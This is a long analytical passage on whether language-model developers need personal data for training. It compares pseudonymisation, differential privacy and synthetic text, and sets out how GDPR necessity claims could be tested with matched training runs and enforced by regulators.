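Hospitals have strong reasons to pseudonymise notes before training, and software finds names in them fairly well. Lukas and colleagues cite a recogniser that catches 97% of names in clinical text but only 80% of care unit numbers. At the 97% rate, it would miss about 15,000 names in 100,000 notes with five names each. Replacing the detected names with realistic invented ones makes it harder for a reader to tell which names are real. Differential privacy can complement this by limiting the damage from the real names that remain.

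The Amazon results give some idea of which clinical tasks would suffer. Deciding whether a note mentions chest pain shouldn't depend on the patient's name. Working out whether a fever began before or after an operation depends on the dates, so deleting them would seriously hurt performance on that task. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same number of days would preserve the intervals. Poorly designed scrubbing software can also delete medical content, for example by mistaking the "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" for a person's name. A hospital can measure these effects with fairly little compute by fine-tuning the same base model on original and pseudonymised notes, since each run is far smaller than a pretraining run.

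Pseudonymised notes may still be personal data, for instance if they combine a rare diagnosis, an unusual job and a small town.

### The unprotected base model

Private fine-tuning usually starts from a base model that learned from ordinary web text without any privacy guarantee. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, argue that it is misleading to call the result private. In their example, a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with a very strict privacy budget of ε = 0.1. A user, Peter W., starts typing a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it with the correct number. The company can truthfully say that the guarantee covers only the messages. The company is invented, but Peter W. is real, and GPT-2 did memorize his number, which he once put in a report to the government.

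Tramèr and colleagues point out that people often publish details for one purpose, and that others publish details about them without their knowledge. They worry that people who see their data leak from a "private" model will stop trusting differential privacy where it does protect them, as in a census. Fine-tuning does little to remove what the base model has memorised. In Marek and colleagues' tests, most methods left more than 460 memorised pretraining passages in the model, and the most effective left about 430.

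Another objection is that the "private" data in many experiments is ordinary web text, much like the text the base model has already seen, so good scores may be weak evidence of how well a model would do on hospital records. In image recognition, a model trained only with DP scored 39% on a standard test of everyday objects with ε = 8, while one first trained on four billion web images scored 87% with ε = 1. But the second model had probably already learned to recognise most of the objects. The same approach might do much worse on medical scans, where one general model trained on web images scored 59.6%, barely better than guessing.

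Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which private fine-tuning on chest X-rays came close to the best results without privacy protection, though the study didn't include a model trained from scratch for comparison. For language, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) finds that general web pretraining still seems to help when the private text is quite different. It also identifies a trade-off, in that a closer resemblance between the pretraining text and the private records improves the model but makes it harder to believe that the pretraining text wasn't sensitive. Ramesh and colleagues add that the privacy guarantee assumes the private records were not in the pretraining corpus, which outsiders can't check if the developer keeps the corpus secret.

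Researchers who use public base models have given several replies:

- Yu and colleagues note that the base models they used had already been released, so any harm from them had already happened. That is reasonable for a laboratory experiment with an old model. It doesn't help a company that trains a new base model, or one that puts an old one in front of millions of new users.
- Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues agree with the concerns but argue that some unprotected data may be unavoidable. The amount can be small, though, and could come from people who consent. In an image experiment they cite, treating 4% of the data as public raised the accuracy of a private model from 64.9% to about 72%.
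- Li and colleagues suggest building more carefully chosen public corpora for pretraining. The Common Pile is a step in that direction, although it still contains court decisions and forum posts.

A developer could also fine-tune privately from a base model trained with DP from the start, such as VaultGemma. That would answer most of the objection, but the developer would have to accept VaultGemma's weaknesses as well.

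For the necessity test, the small losses in fine-tuning therefore suggest only that a company can often protect its own customers' records with little loss of capability. They don't show whether the base model's developer needed everyone else's data.

### What chat logs add

Assistant developers probably most want to fine-tune on their own users' conversations, which the six American companies examined by King and Saade use for training by default. Google's keyboard models show that users' text can be valuable. Xu and colleagues found that pretraining on web pages saved about 1,000 rounds of training, but that more web text eventually stopped improving the final model. After pretraining, Google still trained on what people typed, presumably because web pages are a poor guide to how people write to their friends.

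Keyboards are an imperfect comparison for assistants. A keyboard has to predict exactly what its users type, so their typing is the ideal training text, whereas the answers in an assistant's logs were written by the model itself. Developers can learn from the logs what people ask for, how they phrase it and when they complain or rephrase a question, but to train the assistant to give better answers, they still need some way to judge which replies were good.

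Li and colleagues' chat experiment offers a little evidence about the value of conversations in general. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 that Microsoft had trained further on Reddit discussions, on the same small talk. Without DP, DialoGPT had a perplexity of 14.3 and GPT-2 of the same size 15.4. With ε = 8, the figures were 16.8 and 19.3. The Reddit training therefore helped, and helped more under DP. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from conversational style and how much from personal details, and Reddit threads differ from chats with an assistant.

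Even if the Cologne court was right that Meta could not rely on users' chats alone, that shows only that chat logs can't replace all other training data, not how much they add. A developer could measure this with two matched runs, one using the logs and the other using the same number of conversations from paid writers or consenting users.

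## Whether synthetic text can replace personal data

A company that doesn't want to train on people's records can have a language model write substitutes for them. There are three main methods:

- Rewriting: a model paraphrases each record and changes or leaves out details that could identify the person.
- Generating new records with a privacy guarantee: a model writes records that resemble the real ones as a group, under differential privacy (DP).
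- Synthetic pretraining: a developer trains a new model from the start on text that other models wrote, with little or no ordinary web text.

Rewriting and private generation replace a particular collection, such as one hospital's notes, while synthetic pretraining would replace the web crawl. Synthetic pretraining therefore matters most for developers who say that a general assistant needs personal data.

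### Six ways to train on patient records

*Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, compared rewriting with other protections under the same conditions. The researchers used a program that invents realistic patients to make 5,000 medical records, with names, addresses, diagnoses and drugs. They added 100 canaries, which are records containing a secret that a model can learn only from the training data. Each secret was the name of a made-up drug, such as Mabsartinib. Twenty canaries appeared once, and four more groups of twenty appeared 4, 16, 32 and 64 times respectively.

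They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and gpt-oss-20b, in six ways:

1. Direct fine-tuning used the records unchanged.
2. Scrubbing used OpenAI's Privacy Filter to replace identifiers with placeholders.
3. DP-SGD added noise during training, with ε = 8.
4. Goldfish ignored about a quarter of the tokens when scoring the model's predictions, to make it harder to memorise a whole passage.
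5. Plain rewriting had a language model paraphrase every record and keep all the medical facts.
6. Privacy-aware rewriting had a language model replace details rare enough to identify the patient with plausible invented ones.

To measure leakage, the team gave each model a canary record cut off just before the invented drug's name, then ranked the true name against 6,300 similar made-up names by the probability the model assigned to each. The exposure score is log₂(6,301 ÷ rank), which is 12.6 if the true name ranks first and would average about 1.4 if the ranking were random.

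| Treatment | Exposure: Qwen | Exposure: gpt-oss | Secret ranked first: Qwen | Secret ranked first: gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 1.39 | 0% | 0% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 12.22 | 10.98 | 86% | 73% |
| Scrubbing | 12.16 | 10.76 | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish | 10.38 | 8.90 | 53% | 37% |
| DP-SGD | 1.74 | 1.56 | 0% | 0% |
| Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 4.46 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 1.71 | 5% | 1% |
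| Plain rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 7.85 | 4.91 | 30% | 7% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 | 4.03 | 24% | 6% |

Scrubbing made almost no difference because the filter left the drug name in place, since it isn't an identifier. However, the test supplies the rest of the patient's record, so it measures what someone who already has most of a record could learn.

The team also calculated how often a model would write the secret if asked to continue the record once. After direct fine-tuning, Qwen would write a drug name from a single record 16% of the time and one repeated 64 times 99% of the time. Scrubbing lowered these rates to 7% and 94%. The larger gpt-oss-20b would write a name it had seen once in about one in 37,000 attempts, but one repeated 64 times in 69% of attempts. With privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5, the typical secret was no more likely to appear than in a model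 that had never seen the records, though a few still leaked.

Direct fine-tuning gave the most capable models. DP-SGD leaked least but reduced capability substantially. Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 leaked little more than DP-SGD and scored only slightly below direct fine-tuning on capability. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider it the best balance between privacy and capability.

### Why rewriting may look better than it is

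The comparison may be unfair to DP-SGD. With batches of about 512 and two passes over 7,340 records, DP-SGD would have made about 29 updates, while ordinary training in batches of four made about 3,670. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by Google researchers, warns that researchers can easily underestimate a private model if they don't search thoroughly for good settings. So few updates could also explain part of DP-SGD's low leakage.

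The capability measures are narrow too. The team checked how well each model predicted unseen records and the last drug in each record, but not whether it could summarise a note or answer a doctor's question. A familiar layout may raise these scores. In the paper's worked example, plain rewriting turned a record into paragraphs or bullet points, while privacy-aware rewriting kept the original order and headings. This could be why the privacy-aware versions scored better on capability even though they changed more facts.

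Some of the changed facts were medical. The patient in the example is a 29-year-old woman who has had heart bypass surgery and a miscarriage. GPT-5.5's privacy-aware version gives her a new name, age and address, drops the invented drug and replaces the bypass with a less invasive procedure. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B changes the miscarriage to an ectopic pregnancy and lists a hormonal IUD as taken by mouth. When the small model summarised the record and then expanded the summary, it produced a 29-year-old with "menopausal lung cancer". A model trained on such records could learn false medical information, and the team's measures might barely detect it.

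The canaries also make removing rare details look harmless, because a model doesn't need to know about a drug that doesn't exist. In a real hospital, a new drug that only three patients take could help identify them, but it could also be worth learning about. Feldman's theory of one-off examples predicts that removing such details would make a model less capable, an effect this experiment couldn't detect.

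The study also has more routine limits. The team ran each experiment with a single random seed, and copies of the canaries made up almost a third of the training records. A program generated the records, so they lack the abbreviations, spelling mistakes and family stories of real notes.

The study also found that making five different rewrites of each record was no better than training five times on one rewrite. When another language model compared the rewrites with the originals, its privacy ratings matched the measured leakage well (a rank correlation of 0.89), but the rewrites it rated higher for quality tended to produce less capable models (a rank correlation of −0.64). A hospital would therefore have to train a model on its rewritten notes and test it to find out how useful they are for training.

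### Whether synthetic records are anonymous

The GDPR would not apply to the rewritten records if they were legally anonymous, but it is doubtful that the patient's record in the worked example is. GPT-5.5's version keeps most of her long list of problems, including poor housing, social isolation, anaemia and a lost pregnancy. Someone who knew her might recognise the combination despite the new name and age.

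Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, examine the legal question for tables of data, such as customer or census records. They quote the European Commission's research centre, which says synthetic data makes attacks on people's identity "virtually impossible". They disagree, because the model that generates the data can memorise and reproduce real records.

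Data protection authorities in Britain and the EU look for three risks when they assess anonymity, and Ganev and De Cristofaro match each one to an attack that would reveal it:

- Singling out means isolating one person in the data. An attacker can query the generating model repeatedly and look for records that are unusually specific or keep coming back.
- Linkability means connecting a person to the data. An attacker can train similar models with and without somebody's record, then check which of them the real model resembles more.
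- Inference means working out an unknown fact about somebody. In some published attacks on synthetic tables, the attacker guessed such facts with up to 95% accuracy.

About half of the leading synthetic data vendors rely only on similarity tests to show that their data is private. These tests measure the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real one, and a dataset passes if the typical distance is large enough. Ganev and De Cristofaro object that these averages can hide serious problems for unusual people, who are the easiest to recognise. They think differential privacy can be enough for anonymity in the right circumstances, but that similarity tests are unlikely to be.

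These attacks were on tables, so they don't show how much synthetic prose would expose people. But Zhao and colleagues cite *The Canary's Echo* (2025), an audit of text written by language models, to support the point that an attacker may still be able to tell from such text whether a particular record was in the original data.

Making synthetic records from real ones also uses personal data. A hospital that sends its notes to GPT-5.5 for rewriting has to justify sending them to another company. It could avoid that by running an open model on its own computers, but the small open rewriter in the experiment left far more secrets in its output.

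### Generating text with a privacy guarantee

Ponomareva and colleagues describe three ways to generate synthetic text with differential privacy.

One way to make synthetic text with a privacy guarantee is to fine-tune a generator with DP-SGD. The developer puts a short label in front of each private text, such as the type of business and the star rating for a customer review. After training, the developer gives the generator only the labels, and it writes new reviews to match. It can write any number of them without weakening the guarantee, which covers everything the trained model produces. This method gives the best text when there is enough private data, usually records from at least tens of thousands of people.

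In DP inference, the model reads private records without training on them. The software spreads the records over many prompts, each with a request for a similar text. For every new token, it combines the predictions from all the prompts, selects one token with some randomness and adds it to each prompt. Every token uses some of the privacy budget, so longer texts use more of it. Early versions produced about a dozen examples, and later ones produce thousands.

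Private evolution keeps the records away from the generator altogether:

1. The generator writes a pool of candidate texts using only public information, such as "reviews for steakhouse restaurants".
2. Another program converts every candidate and every private record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each private record votes for the candidate closest to it.
3. The software adds noise to the vote counts and keeps the candidates with the most votes.
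4. The generator writes variations on those, and the voting starts again.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DP-RFT*, use a similar idea to train the generator. They score each generated text by its average similarity to the private records, add noise, and reward the generator for high scores. They compared this method with private evolution and private fine-tuning on the real text. In each case they fine-tuned GPT-2 on up to 2,000 texts and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token of unseen real text.

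| Text | Real text, no DP | Real text, ε = 1 | DP-RFT, ε = 1 | Private evolution, ε = 1 | Generator with no private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 40.33 | 41.64 | 36.75 | 34.55 | 33.04 |
| BBC news articles | 39.13 | 39.32 | 33.92 | 32.25 | 33.49 |
| Chatbot conversations | 51.00 | 47.06 | 45.03 | 43.46 | 33.00 |
| Meeting transcripts | 47.00 | 42.13 | 33.38 | 34.02 | 24.00 |

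Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the real text with differential privacy worked better than using synthetic text in all four cases. The gap was about two points for chatbot conversations and more than eight for meetings between people. Language models wrote much of the text in the chatbot conversations, so another model can probably imitate it more easily. For news articles, the private data hardly helped the generator.

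The figures need some caution. Two of the models trained on real text scored higher with DP than without it, which suggests that the versions without DP had poor settings. The result reversed with BERT-Small, another small model, where private training on the real medical abstracts gave an accuracy of 6% at ε = 1, compared with 16.79% for synthetic text. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because they had to adapt BERT-Small, which normally fills in missing words, to predict the next word.

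Newer methods may also narrow the gap. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (October 2026) describes a method that protects the embeddings of private texts with DP and then steers a text generator towards them. The method beat both private evolution and DP-SGD fine-tuning on two datasets.

Private synthetic text has practical advantages even when it is somewhat worse. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that a developer can read, label and filter it, and can use it to train models too large for DP training. But, as with DP training, a guarantee for single records gives much less protection to a patient who has many records, and models will learn little about rare cases from the text.

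### Pretraining on synthetic text

The company PleIAs and several European universities have gone furthest in publicly replacing web text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that they generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They trained two smaller helper models on examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One helper wrote about a hundred questions for each passage, and the other wrote answers, including its reasoning, using the passage and a related one. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so that models would learn to admit when they don't know something.

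The team trained three 600-million-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining text. They then briefly fine-tuned the two that were not pretrained on SYNTH so that those models could answer test questions.

| Pretraining text | 22 multiple-choice tests (%) | 8 tests with open answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| SYNTH | 42.2 | 24.3 |

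This is a large gain, but guessing would score about 25% on the multiple-choice tests, so the other two models had learned almost nothing that these tests measure, and neither had trained on an ordinary web crawl. Qwen3-0.6B is a fairer comparison. It is the same size as the SYNTH model, trained on more than 200 times as many tokens, and beat it by 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 on open answers. A small model trained on mostly encyclopaedic synthetic text can therefore get close to its peers, though it falls well behind on tests of broad web knowledge.

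A SYNTH model can answer few questions about topics outside its source articles. When asked about 600 such topics, about a quarter of them people, a larger SYNTH model declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for topics in the sources. When it did answer, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 82% for topics in the sources. A comparable model trained on web text declined only 7% of the time and was 81% accurate.

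Whoever chooses the articles largely decides which people the model learns about, which is partly an advantage for privacy and similar to keeping names only for people with a Wikipedia page. But the corpus still contains personal data about living public figures, and no matched model has been trained without them. SYNTH is also weak evidence about the strongest assistants, because its largest model uses only about a billion of its 13 billion parameters at a time and the corpus doesn't yet cover programming or long tasks with tools.

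More often, developers rephrase web pages and mix the result with other text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on such a mix averaged 60.8% on its tests, better than all but the strongest 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens. Rephrasing improves the text but doesn't necessarily remove the people in it, and it could make a model more likely to remember them. *It's All Training* cites earlier work showing that models remember facts better from varied rewrites than from exact repetition. A model would probably remember Dorota Finch's illness better from a hundred paraphrases of her bakery notice than from a hundred copies, and software that looks for matching wording would not remove the paraphrases as duplicates.

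The evidence is thinnest for local language and culture, the need Meta cited in Cologne. About a fifth of SYNTH is in languages other than English, but its makers acknowledge that English sources shaped those parts. *BhashaKritika* (2025) tests substitution more directly for Indian languages. Its developers continued training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 50 billion tokens, 30% of them in Indian languages. One version used web text for that 30%, and the other used synthetic text. They concluded that good synthetic text can be an effective substitute. But the model had already learned from ordinary text, and the other 70% of the mix still included web pages. The benchmarks also don't show whether the model writes the way people in one town talk to each other.

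### The generator learned from people too

One objection to all these methods is that they are circular. GPT-5.5, Gemini and the open models that wrote the synthetic text were themselves trained on huge collections of human writing, including personal data. If a synthetic corpus is good only because its generator was trained on millions of people's posts, its quality doesn't show that a developer could have done without those posts.

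The usual reply is that this processing need not happen again. Once a capable generator exists, many companies can use it without scraping the web themselves. The SYNTH team did this with 81,264 requests to Gemini and helper models built on Gemma, an open model, and anyone who trains on the published corpus can skip those steps too. Ponomareva and colleagues make a similar argument about private records. Ideally, one company does the difficult anonymisation once, and everyone who uses the resulting text benefits.

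This reply is convincing for a company that wants a small or specialised model, because an existing generator may give it a less intrusive way to achieve its purpose. It is much weaker for a company that trains the generators. If building the first good generator required personal data, building a better one may too, and synthetic text from the old one can't settle whether it does. Generators also have to learn new slang and new habits. Encyclopaedia articles can supply new facts, but they are a poor source for learning how people talk.

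Synthetic text can also pass on the generator's faults. A generator that has memorised somebody's phone number, as GPT-2 memorised Peter W.'s, can write it into the new corpus, so the developer still has to check the output for identifiers. Errors can also build up if each generation of models learns only from the one before. The SYNTH team tries to prevent this by basing every answer on a real passage, so its method still needs human writing, though not necessarily about private people.

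The circularity objection could be tested. Researchers could train two generators on the same text, one with personal data and one with as much of it removed as possible, use each to generate a corpus from the same sources, and train matched models on the two corpora. If the models performed equally well, the personal data used to train the generator would have contributed little to the model trained on its output. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Equal performance wouldn't satisfy critics such as Korff, who think the original collection was unlawful, but it would make it harder for the next company to argue that it has to collect personal data again.

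## Whether outsiders can test the claim that no less invasive means exists

Experiments cannot prove that no less invasive means exists, because the claim covers every possible alternative. But researchers can test alternatives one at a time, and a single less invasive one that worked as well would refute the claim. Without the developer's help, they can test only what their own data and computing power allow. The law determines what the developer has to show, and it may soon change.

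### Making the claim specific

A test needs a purpose, a class of data, a named alternative, a measure and a margin, which is the largest loss that still counts as "equally effective". The table uses invented details to show how a loose claim like Meta's in Cologne might become testable.

| Part | Loose claim | Testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Better AI for Europeans | An assistant that answers everyday questions in German, including regional ones |
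| Class of data | What people post | The names of people in posts by adults in Germany |
| Alternative | Anonymised data | The same posts, with a consistent label in place of each name |
| Measure | Quality | The share of 2,000 prepared questions that the model answers acceptably, judged by local people who don't know which model wrote the answer |
| Margin | As good | At most 1 percentage point lower |

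Researchers would then train matched runs on the original and the altered posts, and report how many names the software missed.

The margin is a legal or political choice that statistics can't supply, and it depends on how strictly a regulator reads "just as effectively".

Everyone should agree on all five parts before seeing any scores. Suppose the alternative is exactly as good, and a developer compares the models on 20 unrelated benchmarks, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance that at least one benchmark wrongly shows a loss is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer who picks the measure after seeing the scores will therefore usually find one on which the names look useful.

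### How many training runs it takes

The number of runs depends on how large the chance variation between identical runs is compared with the margin. A standard approximation gives the number for each arm of the experiment, meaning each group of models trained on the same version of the data:

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / m²

Here σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs and m is the margin. With z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.84, an alternative that is really a full margin worse has at most a 5% chance of passing, and one that is really just as good has an 80% chance.

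If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the margin is 1 point, the number of runs needed per arm is 2 × 0.25 × 6.18 / 1, or about 3.1. Because researchers must estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs, they need about four per arm, or eight in total. With three per arm, an equally good alternative would pass only about 64% of the time.

| Margin (points) | Runs per arm |
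|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 13 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, apart from the small-sample correction. The formula assumes that the alternative is exactly as good. If it is half a point worse, researchers need about 13 runs per arm to show that it is within 1 point.

Suppose four models trained on the original posts score 70.4, 70.6, 70.9 and 71.3, and four trained on pseudonymised posts score 70.1, 70.3, 70.7 and 70.9. The averages are 70.8 and 70.5, so the measured loss from pseudonymising is 0.3 points. The uncertainty is about half a point either way, so the true effect could be anything from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 0.8.

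With a margin of 1 point, a critic of the developer could use this result to show that pseudonymised posts are equally effective. With a margin of half a point, the result doesn't settle whether the loss is smaller or larger than the margin. Whoever has the burden of proof then loses, so a developer who has that burden can't rely on an inconclusive result from a small or sloppy experiment.

### A precedent from web-crawling opt-outs

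The closest published precedent concerns copyright. Many websites use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay away, and developers have worried that complying would make their models worse. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this outside the big companies, at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zürich, in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*

The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. They removed every page from sites that, as of January 2025, blocked any crawler on their list, which cut the corpus by 8%. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on 100 billion tokens of the original corpus and one on 100 billion tokens of the filtered corpus. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens. The table shows three of the ten general benchmarks and the reported average for all ten.

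| Test | All pages | Opted-out sites removed | News sites removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (hard science questions) | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Winogrande (choosing which of two things a sentence means) | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average of ten tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that respecting the opt-outs has almost no effect on general knowledge. The averages support this, but each comes from a single model, and the Winogrande scores suggest how noisy such a comparison can be. Guessing would score 50% on that test, and it is hard to see why removing newspapers and science sites should improve the result by five points. The average for the other nine tests is 41.4 with all pages and 41.1 without the opted-out ones, so excluding Winogrande turns the small average gain into an equally small loss.

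If the average varied by 0.5 points between runs, as in the invented example, one model per arm could rule out a loss of more than about 0.9 points, just enough for a margin of 1 point. But nobody can tell from single runs whether 0.5 is the right figure.

The researchers did find losses on narrower tests. The model trained without the opted-out pages was worse at answering questions based on tables and lists, and at resisting claims altered to mislead it. To save computation, they also continued training a model that had already been trained on the permitted pages, with or without some of the excluded ones. Adding the excluded medical pages noticeably improved its medical knowledge. An average over general benchmarks can therefore hide a loss that matters a lot for one purpose.

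The study also shows how hard it is to remove a source completely. The researchers measured the share of documents that had a run of 50 words or word pieces in common with pages from the *New York Times* website. Removal reduced this share only from 0.354% to 0.267%, because other sites had republished the articles. Copies of what a site published about a person would survive in the same way.

The result is weak evidence about personal data because the sites that opted out were mostly publishers of news, science and health information. Removing them raised the share of personal blogs in the corpus, so the filtered version may well have contained more writing by private people than the original.

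The cheaper method doesn't transfer easily either, because it needs a starting model that has never seen the data in question. For names, that would mean a good model trained without them, and the models in *Knowledgeless Language Models* are tiny by current standards. Continuing to train an ordinary model on text without names doesn't work, because the model retains most of its information about people.

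### Planting invented people in the training data

Controlled experiments can also measure how much a treatment protects people. For *Hubble*, a suite of open models, Wei, Godbole and colleagues added invented biographies and other text to an ordinary web corpus and measured what the models remembered.

Each invented biography has nine attributes, such as a name, a nationality, a birthday and an ID number. A program filled in a template with these attributes, choosing names that fit the nationality. The team also planted real European human rights judgments, which describe the people involved, and made-up dialogues under random usernames. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Items that appeared zero times were the control, since a model can only guess their details.

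The eight core models form four matched pairs, each with one model trained on the planted text and one trained without it. The pairs cover every combination of two model sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two corpus lengths (100 and 500 billion tokens). The planted items, including test questions and book passages, came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on how often an item appears relative to the size of the corpus. A password that appears once is easier to extract from a model trained on 100 billion tokens than from one trained on 500 billion. They also trained six more models with the items planted only during certain stages, and found that a model can forget sensitive text that appears only early in training. They recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus and placing it early in training.

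Like differential privacy, the first recommendation calls for more text, which conflicts with data minimisation. The second involves no extra collection, so outsiders could fairly ask a developer who says it has minimised the intrusion whether it tried this.

The models with planted text were no worse at general tasks than those without it. This doesn't show that removing real personal data would be harmless, because the planted text was a tiny addition to the corpus and no benchmark tests whether a model knows an invented person's birthday. The suite measures the benefit of a protection more than the capability lost to it, and a necessity test has to consider both.

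The public models, code and data provide most of what outsiders would need to measure how much capability is lost when names in the training data are replaced. Researchers could reuse the setup, replace every name in the base corpus instead of adding biographies, and train a new set of matched pairs. They could then measure both the loss on general tasks and the drop in memorisation in the same models.

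### What outsiders cannot reproduce

Researchers with an open corpus can count identifiers, compare scrubbing tools, and train small models on altered and unaltered text. With access to any finished model, they can also measure what information about people it reproduces. They can't find out how the model would have performed without some of its training data unless they know what that data was and can train another model.

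Outsiders cannot test some claims because the data is secret. Only Meta, for example, has the Facebook posts needed to test whether they improve a model's handling of regional German. Outsiders could at best run a similar test on public forum pages in the same dialects. If names made no difference there, Meta would have to explain why it needed them, but it could still argue that its posts are different.

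The table estimates the compute needed for an experiment with four runs per arm, using the formula that McKenna and colleagues used, six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Tokens per run | Operations per run | Operations for eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out study, 1.5 billion parameters | 100 billion | 9 × 10²⁰ | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Hubble, 8 billion parameters | 500 billion | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.9 × 10²³ |
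| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

One run at the scale of Apertus takes about 7,000 times as much computation as one in the opt-out study. A university can't repeat such a run eight times, and a regulator would struggle to justify ordering a company to do so. Developers can also fairly object that the electricity and money would be out of proportion to a question about, say, phone numbers. But developers can run the test on smaller models, as they presumably do when choosing between datasets.

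Small models know few rare facts to begin with, so tests on them probably underestimate how much recall a large model loses. These tests may also overstate any gain in reading.

One remedy is to run the comparison at several model sizes and see whether the gap grows or shrinks. Google's team did something similar to predict VaultGemma's loss, but its largest test model was about three quarters of VaultGemma's size. Loss also measures how well a model predicts text, not how useful it is. A steady trend across three or four sizes would still be much better evidence than a statement from a product director.

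### Who has to prove necessity

Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes a developer that decides how to use personal data responsible for showing that the use complies with the regulation's principles, including data minimisation. If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, Article 35 also requires a written assessment beforehand that covers whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. Developers don't have to publish these assessments, so outsiders rarely learn what alternatives a company considered.

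The proof required depends on the setting. The Cologne court accepted that Meta had to prove necessity, but urgent proceedings required only a credible case. In a full trial or a regulator's investigation, a developer would normally have to offer stronger proof.

Regulators have strong powers to ask for it. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they may:

- order a company to provide any information they need for their work;
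- carry out data protection audits;
- obtain access to the personal data itself, and to the company's premises and equipment;
- order a company to bring its processing into line with the law, or limit or ban the processing.

Breaking the GDPR's basic principles can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The article doesn't mention experiments, so a company could argue, perhaps correctly, that "information" means what it already knows and that a regulator can't make it train new models. It would be easier for the regulator to ask for the company's evidence that the alternatives are worse. If the company has none, the regulator can conclude that it hasn't met its burden and restrict the processing until it does. The company would then have a strong reason to run the test voluntarily.

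In the best-known public cases, regulators' published demands have not included a comparison of models trained with and without personal data. Italy's data protection authority, whose order led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there in spring 2023, demanded clearer notices, a proper legal ground, ways for people to object, and age checks. Ireland's authority announced in May 2025 that it had required Meta to report on how well its safeguards for AI training worked. Regulators don't publish everything they ask for, so they could have requested such a comparison privately.

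Ireland's data protection authority could set the standard of evidence for a large part of the AI industry. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads the supervision of that company, and noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement on the pending reform, notes that most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland. Other authorities would have only limited ways to go further.

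Article 53 of the AI Act adds some transparency by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission released a template for the summary in July 2025. Under the template, developers list the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, and state whether they used their customers' data or synthetic text. They report the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

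A completed summary could help a tester choose a class of data to test. If it lists a patients' forum among the top domains, anyone can look at the forum and ask why the developer used it. But the template doesn't require developers to state how many people the corpus describes, how well they removed identifiers, or how a model performs without any of the sources. So the summary can show that a developer used a certain kind of data, but somebody would still have to run the comparison to find out whether the developer needed it.

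### When the purpose is very broad

A developer can make almost any data count as necessary by stating a wide enough purpose. If the purpose is "to answer any question a user might ask", a person's phone number is necessary because somebody might ask for it. No experiment can contradict this, since deleting the number makes the model worse at answering that question.

One reply is that a developer can't define its purpose by the data it collects. The GDPR requires purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate, and "knowing what is on the web" describes a collection more than a goal. The third condition for legitimate interest, which weighs the developer's interests against the individual's, also limits what a broad purpose can justify. Even if a phone number is necessary for a purpose, Dorota's interest in not having a chatbot recite it would probably outweigh the developer's interest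 in answering.

Developers of general assistants can raise a serious objection to a short official list of tasks. They can say that their purpose is broad, since people use the same product to write poems, fix spreadsheets and ask about local history. A regulator who picked three of these tasks for the test would in effect decide what assistants are for.

A more workable approach is to test developers' claims against their own benchmarks. Companies publish scores on dozens of benchmarks when they release a model, and presumably use others internally to decide what to train on. If removing a class of data changes none of these scores by more than the ordinary variation between runs, the company will struggle to explain why it needed the data. If the company thinks the benchmarks miss something, such as regional humour, it can add a test for that before the experiment begins.

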